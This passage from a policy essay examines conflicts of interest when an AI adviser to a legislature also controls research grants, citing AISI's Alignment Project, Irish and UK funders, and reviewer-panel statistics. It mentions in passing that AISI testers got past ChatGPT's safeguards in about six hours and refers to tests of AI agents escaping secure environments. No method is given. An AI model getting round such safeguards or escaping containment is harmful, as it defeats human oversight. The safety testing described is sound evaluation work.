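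The award rules deal with part of the problem. An expert at the AI Security Institute (AISI), called a research sponsor, reviews the first, short version of a proposal, then spends several weeks helping each shortlisted team to improve the full one. The sponsor can't sit on the panel that assesses the final version. AISI explains in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that this is to avoid "advocacy bias", since people who have helped to write a proposal tend to like it. AISI also considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, and grantees may not spend the money on lobbying.

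A panel can be independent of the sponsors without being independent of the AI Security Institute (AISI). In an earlier AISI programme on protecting society from AI failures, more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and an outside panel then judged those on merit and potential impact, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. AISI made the final choice of 20, so outsiders had vetted every project it could pick, but they didn't decide which questions got money.

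Grantees also depend on the funder for payment. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, they receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on their progress, and AISI's project team reviews the final report to check that they have done what they agreed. These are ordinary precautions with public money, but a researcher who wants to tell a committee that AISI's tests are badly designed may still be waiting for AISI to pay for the previous month's work.

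Under the same guidance, each funder in the coalition may score applications by its own criteria. The funders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so companies can help decide which AI safety research gets their money. AISI also tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's contribution doesn't seem to have made AISI's testing more lenient. In the spring of 2026, within months of the pledge, AISI's testers got past the safeguards on the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours, as The Indian Express reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. One tough test can't show how AISI treats the company in general, but a critic would have predicted leniency.

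The field is small, so the same names keep appearing. Yoshua Bengio is one of seven experts who guide the Alignment Project's direction and research focus, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. Guiding a programme's direction isn't the same as choosing its grants, and it would be unreasonable to bar a leading researcher's organisation from applying. In its announcement, AISI doesn't say whether Bengio stepped aside from any discussion that affected LawZero. It could easily add a sentence next to each award to an adviser's organisation, saying whether the adviser stepped aside.

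An MP who wanted a second opinion on AISI's advice might well turn to the International AI Safety Report. The report could be entirely sound, but it is less independent of AISI than the MP might assume, because Bengio chairs it and AISI is its secretariat.

AISI's conflict of interest over its own budget is harder to avoid. When its directors wrote to the Prime Minister in November that current safety techniques had significant limitations, they were describing the problem that the Alignment Project pays researchers to solve. The Government's autumn Budget gave AISI another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. That doesn't show that AISI exaggerated, and techUK, a trade body for technology companies, had also asked for more AISI funding. MPs who want to check the case for a bigger budget should ask specialists who wouldn't receive any of the money.

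### The Prime Minister's adviser from AISI

In August 2025 Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser and split her time between the two roles, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). She reported to the Prime Minister and the Science Secretary.

The arrangement ended in September 2026, when Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs because of personal circumstances, the Cabinet Office announced. Some of the overlap continues in her present posts at AISI and the Government's AI Taskforce. A new adviser to the Prime Minister was due to follow, but Burnham was still looking for one in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026).

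Leung is a weaker example of the dual role than Ferguson, because she didn't head the funder. AISI's published rules give its chief technology officer no particular role in awarding grants. But if the Prime Minister had asked her, as his AI adviser, whether AISI was doing good work or deserved more money, she would have been assessing an institute she helped run.

The overlap also had an advantage. Leung had helped to build AISI's research team, and she could explain a new test result to the Prime Minister without waiting for a report. That advantage came from AISI's testing rather than its grants. Burnham could keep it by giving the next adviser full access to AISI's results but no post there.

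### Donors who pay for research and for advisers

A private donor can influence the research and the advice by funding both, even if no one holds both jobs. Open Philanthropy paid for the first Horizon fellows and has been a leading funder of AI safety research. Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, supports the Alignment Project, and Schmidt reportedly helped pay for staff in the Biden administration.

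The main risk is that legislators will mistake one funder's interests for wide agreement. Suppose a fellow in a senator's office recommends a study, its lead researcher testifies, and a campaign group sends a supporting letter. The senator may count three independent sources. If one foundation paid for all three, it may have chosen them because they already thought alike, and people who would have disagreed may have found no one to fund their work. Each of the three may still have reached the conclusion honestly, and they may be right.

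Disclosing who pays the fellow would not reveal who funded the research behind the fellow's briefing. The briefing should therefore also name the funders of the main studies it relies on, which would take perhaps ten minutes. Foundations can fairly answer the wider criticism by saying that for years few others would pay for either the research or the fellows. The remedy is more money from other sources, since banning the foundations would mostly leave Congress with fewer specialists.

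The UK Parliament has the same problem with a public funder. UKRI, the national research funder, pays most of the cost of Parliament's academic leads and also backs the Alignment Project. The leads award no grants, but many British academics will apply to UKRI for their next one. If a committee asked Parliament's AI lead whether UKRI was spending its AI money well, the lead could find it awkward to answer honestly.

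### What a legislature would gain from a dual role

An adviser who awards grants learns a great deal about the field. Reading 800 proposals would show her what researchers plan to do next year, which problems they have given up on and who is good at what. None of this appears in published papers. A legislature's adviser could learn most of this by reading the applications without voting on them, if the funder and the applicants agreed.

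The Irish Government combined the two roles to save money, which is a weak reason. A full-time adviser paid €200,000, the salary SFI offered its director general in 2021, would have cost about 0.1% of what SFI had to allocate that year. An office with staff would cost several times as much, but that is still small compared with a national research budget. The saving matters more to a small parliament with no research fund, but such a parliament has no reason to create a dual role.

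A budget also gives an adviser standing, because laboratories return calls from someone who might fund them. That standing is poorly suited to this job, because the prospect of funding gives laboratories a reason to be agreeable.

The best argument for letting the adviser also allocate research funding is that the adviser could help fill gaps in the evidence, for example by paying for a larger version of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. An adviser without a fund can only recommend such research to the committee.

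A legislature could get this benefit while keeping the two jobs apart. The adviser would write the question and explain which vote depends on it, and a separate research council would choose and pay the research team. This would be slower, and the council might refuse. But if the trial failed, the adviser could say so without criticising her own funding decision.

Even an adviser with no grant programme usually has some money to contract for outside studies, as OTA did. These contracts create milder forms of the same conflicts. A contractor who wants another study next year has a reason to please the office, but the office is usually one of many customers, whereas a researcher may depend on one funder to support a whole laboratory.

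### Thirty grantees among forty experts

Outside review can fail as a safeguard when the adviser has funded most of the possible reviewers. Suppose 40 people are qualified to judge tests of whether AI agents can escape from a secure environment, and 30 of them have grants from her. A committee doubts one of her briefings on the subject and asks for an independent review, so a clerk draws eight of the 40 names at random.

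On average, six of the eight panel members will be grantees. Grantees will make up a majority of the panel about 91% of the time, and about one panel in 13 will consist entirely of grantees. This happens even though the clerk draws the panel fairly at random, because most of the field depends on the adviser for funding.

Suppose all eight reviewers notice a serious mistake in the adviser's briefing, and six of them hold grants from the adviser. The two without grants report the mistake, and each of the six grantees has an even chance of keeping quiet, so on average five reviewers object. A committee that reads all eight reviews will learn of the mistake. A committee that sees only the majority view will miss it about a third of the time, because fewer than five reviewers will have objected. The committee should therefore ask for the separate reviews rather than a vote.

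The clerk could draw only from the ten experts without grants, but that would leave just two in reserve. Some of the ten may also have applied for grants and been rejected, and may judge the adviser too harshly as a result. A popular programme turns down far more applicants than it funds. The Alignment Project, for example, rejected more than 12 applications for each one it funded. A panel of four experts with grants and four without would be better, provided that each reviewer states in the review whether they have a grant.

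Reviewers from neighbouring fields would also help. A statistician or an aviation safety engineer may not know how to build an AI agent, but could judge whether 20 failed escape attempts show that a system is secure. Reviewers from abroad may still depend on the same funder. The first 60 Alignment Project grants went to eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

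The figure of 30 in 40 is deliberately high, and there is no evidence that AISI funds close to that share of AI safety researchers. But in a speciality with a few dozen people, one generous programme could approach that share within a few years.

### Which remedies work on which conflict

The table applies five remedies to the adviser with the £20 million fund. The entries are judgements, because no known test has compared these remedies.

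| Remedy | Advising on her own budget | Judging research she funded | Favouring her programme's questions | Grantees' reluctance to contradict her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the two jobs | Removes it | Removes it for new grants | Reduces it, though she will still have a specialism | Removes it, though they may still fear the new funder |
| Recusal | Works if someone else can advise on the budget | Works if she has funded few of the studies | Fails, as it is unclear when she should step aside | No effect |
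| Independent grant panels | No effect | Helps, as she didn't pick the winners | Little effect if she sets the fund's subject | Helps if grantees believe that the panel decides alone |
| Published dissent | Helps if critics understand the budget | Helps if a critic comes forward | Helps if people outside the programme can take part | Helps only those willing to sign |
| Outside review | Helps if reviewers would get none of the money | Helps if reviewers hold none of her grants | Helps if some reviewers come from other fields | Fails if most reviewers are grantees |

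Recusal works for an adviser with a few conflicts of interest, but a major funder would have to recuse herself from most of her job. Suppose her fund paid for half of all the studies in a field, and a typical briefing relies on six of them. If briefings drew on studies regardless of who funded them, only one in 64 would include none that her fund had paid for. If her fund paid for a fifth of the studies, that share would still be only about one in four.

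SFI's main defence against conflicts of interest was independent grant panels, but these mainly address conflicts in choosing between scientists. To reduce the other conflicts, the legislature would also have to remove the adviser's control over the fund's size and subject. This would leave her with little more than formal duties as a funder.

Publishing dissent takes little effort and is worthwhile under any arrangement, but a grantee has to be brave to disagree publicly with their funder. Anonymity would help less than it might in a bigger field, because a reader who knows all 40 experts can often guess who wrote an objection. Longer grants might help more, because a researcher with four years of guaranteed funding has less to fear from a disagreement with the funder than one on a six-month project. The Alignment Project recommended projects of four to six months.

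Separating the two roles is the only remedy that addresses all four conflicts to some degree, and it costs little. Conflicts from an adviser's earlier work can remain, however. An adviser who used to run the fund should stay out of briefings on the grants she oversaw for a few years. One who comes from a university, as Cunningham did, may have been a grantee herself, and should declare those grants and agree not to apply for new ones during her term. If a legislature inherits a dual role that it can't undo quickly, it should first find someone else to advise on the fund's budget, because that is the one question in which the adviser will always have a stake.
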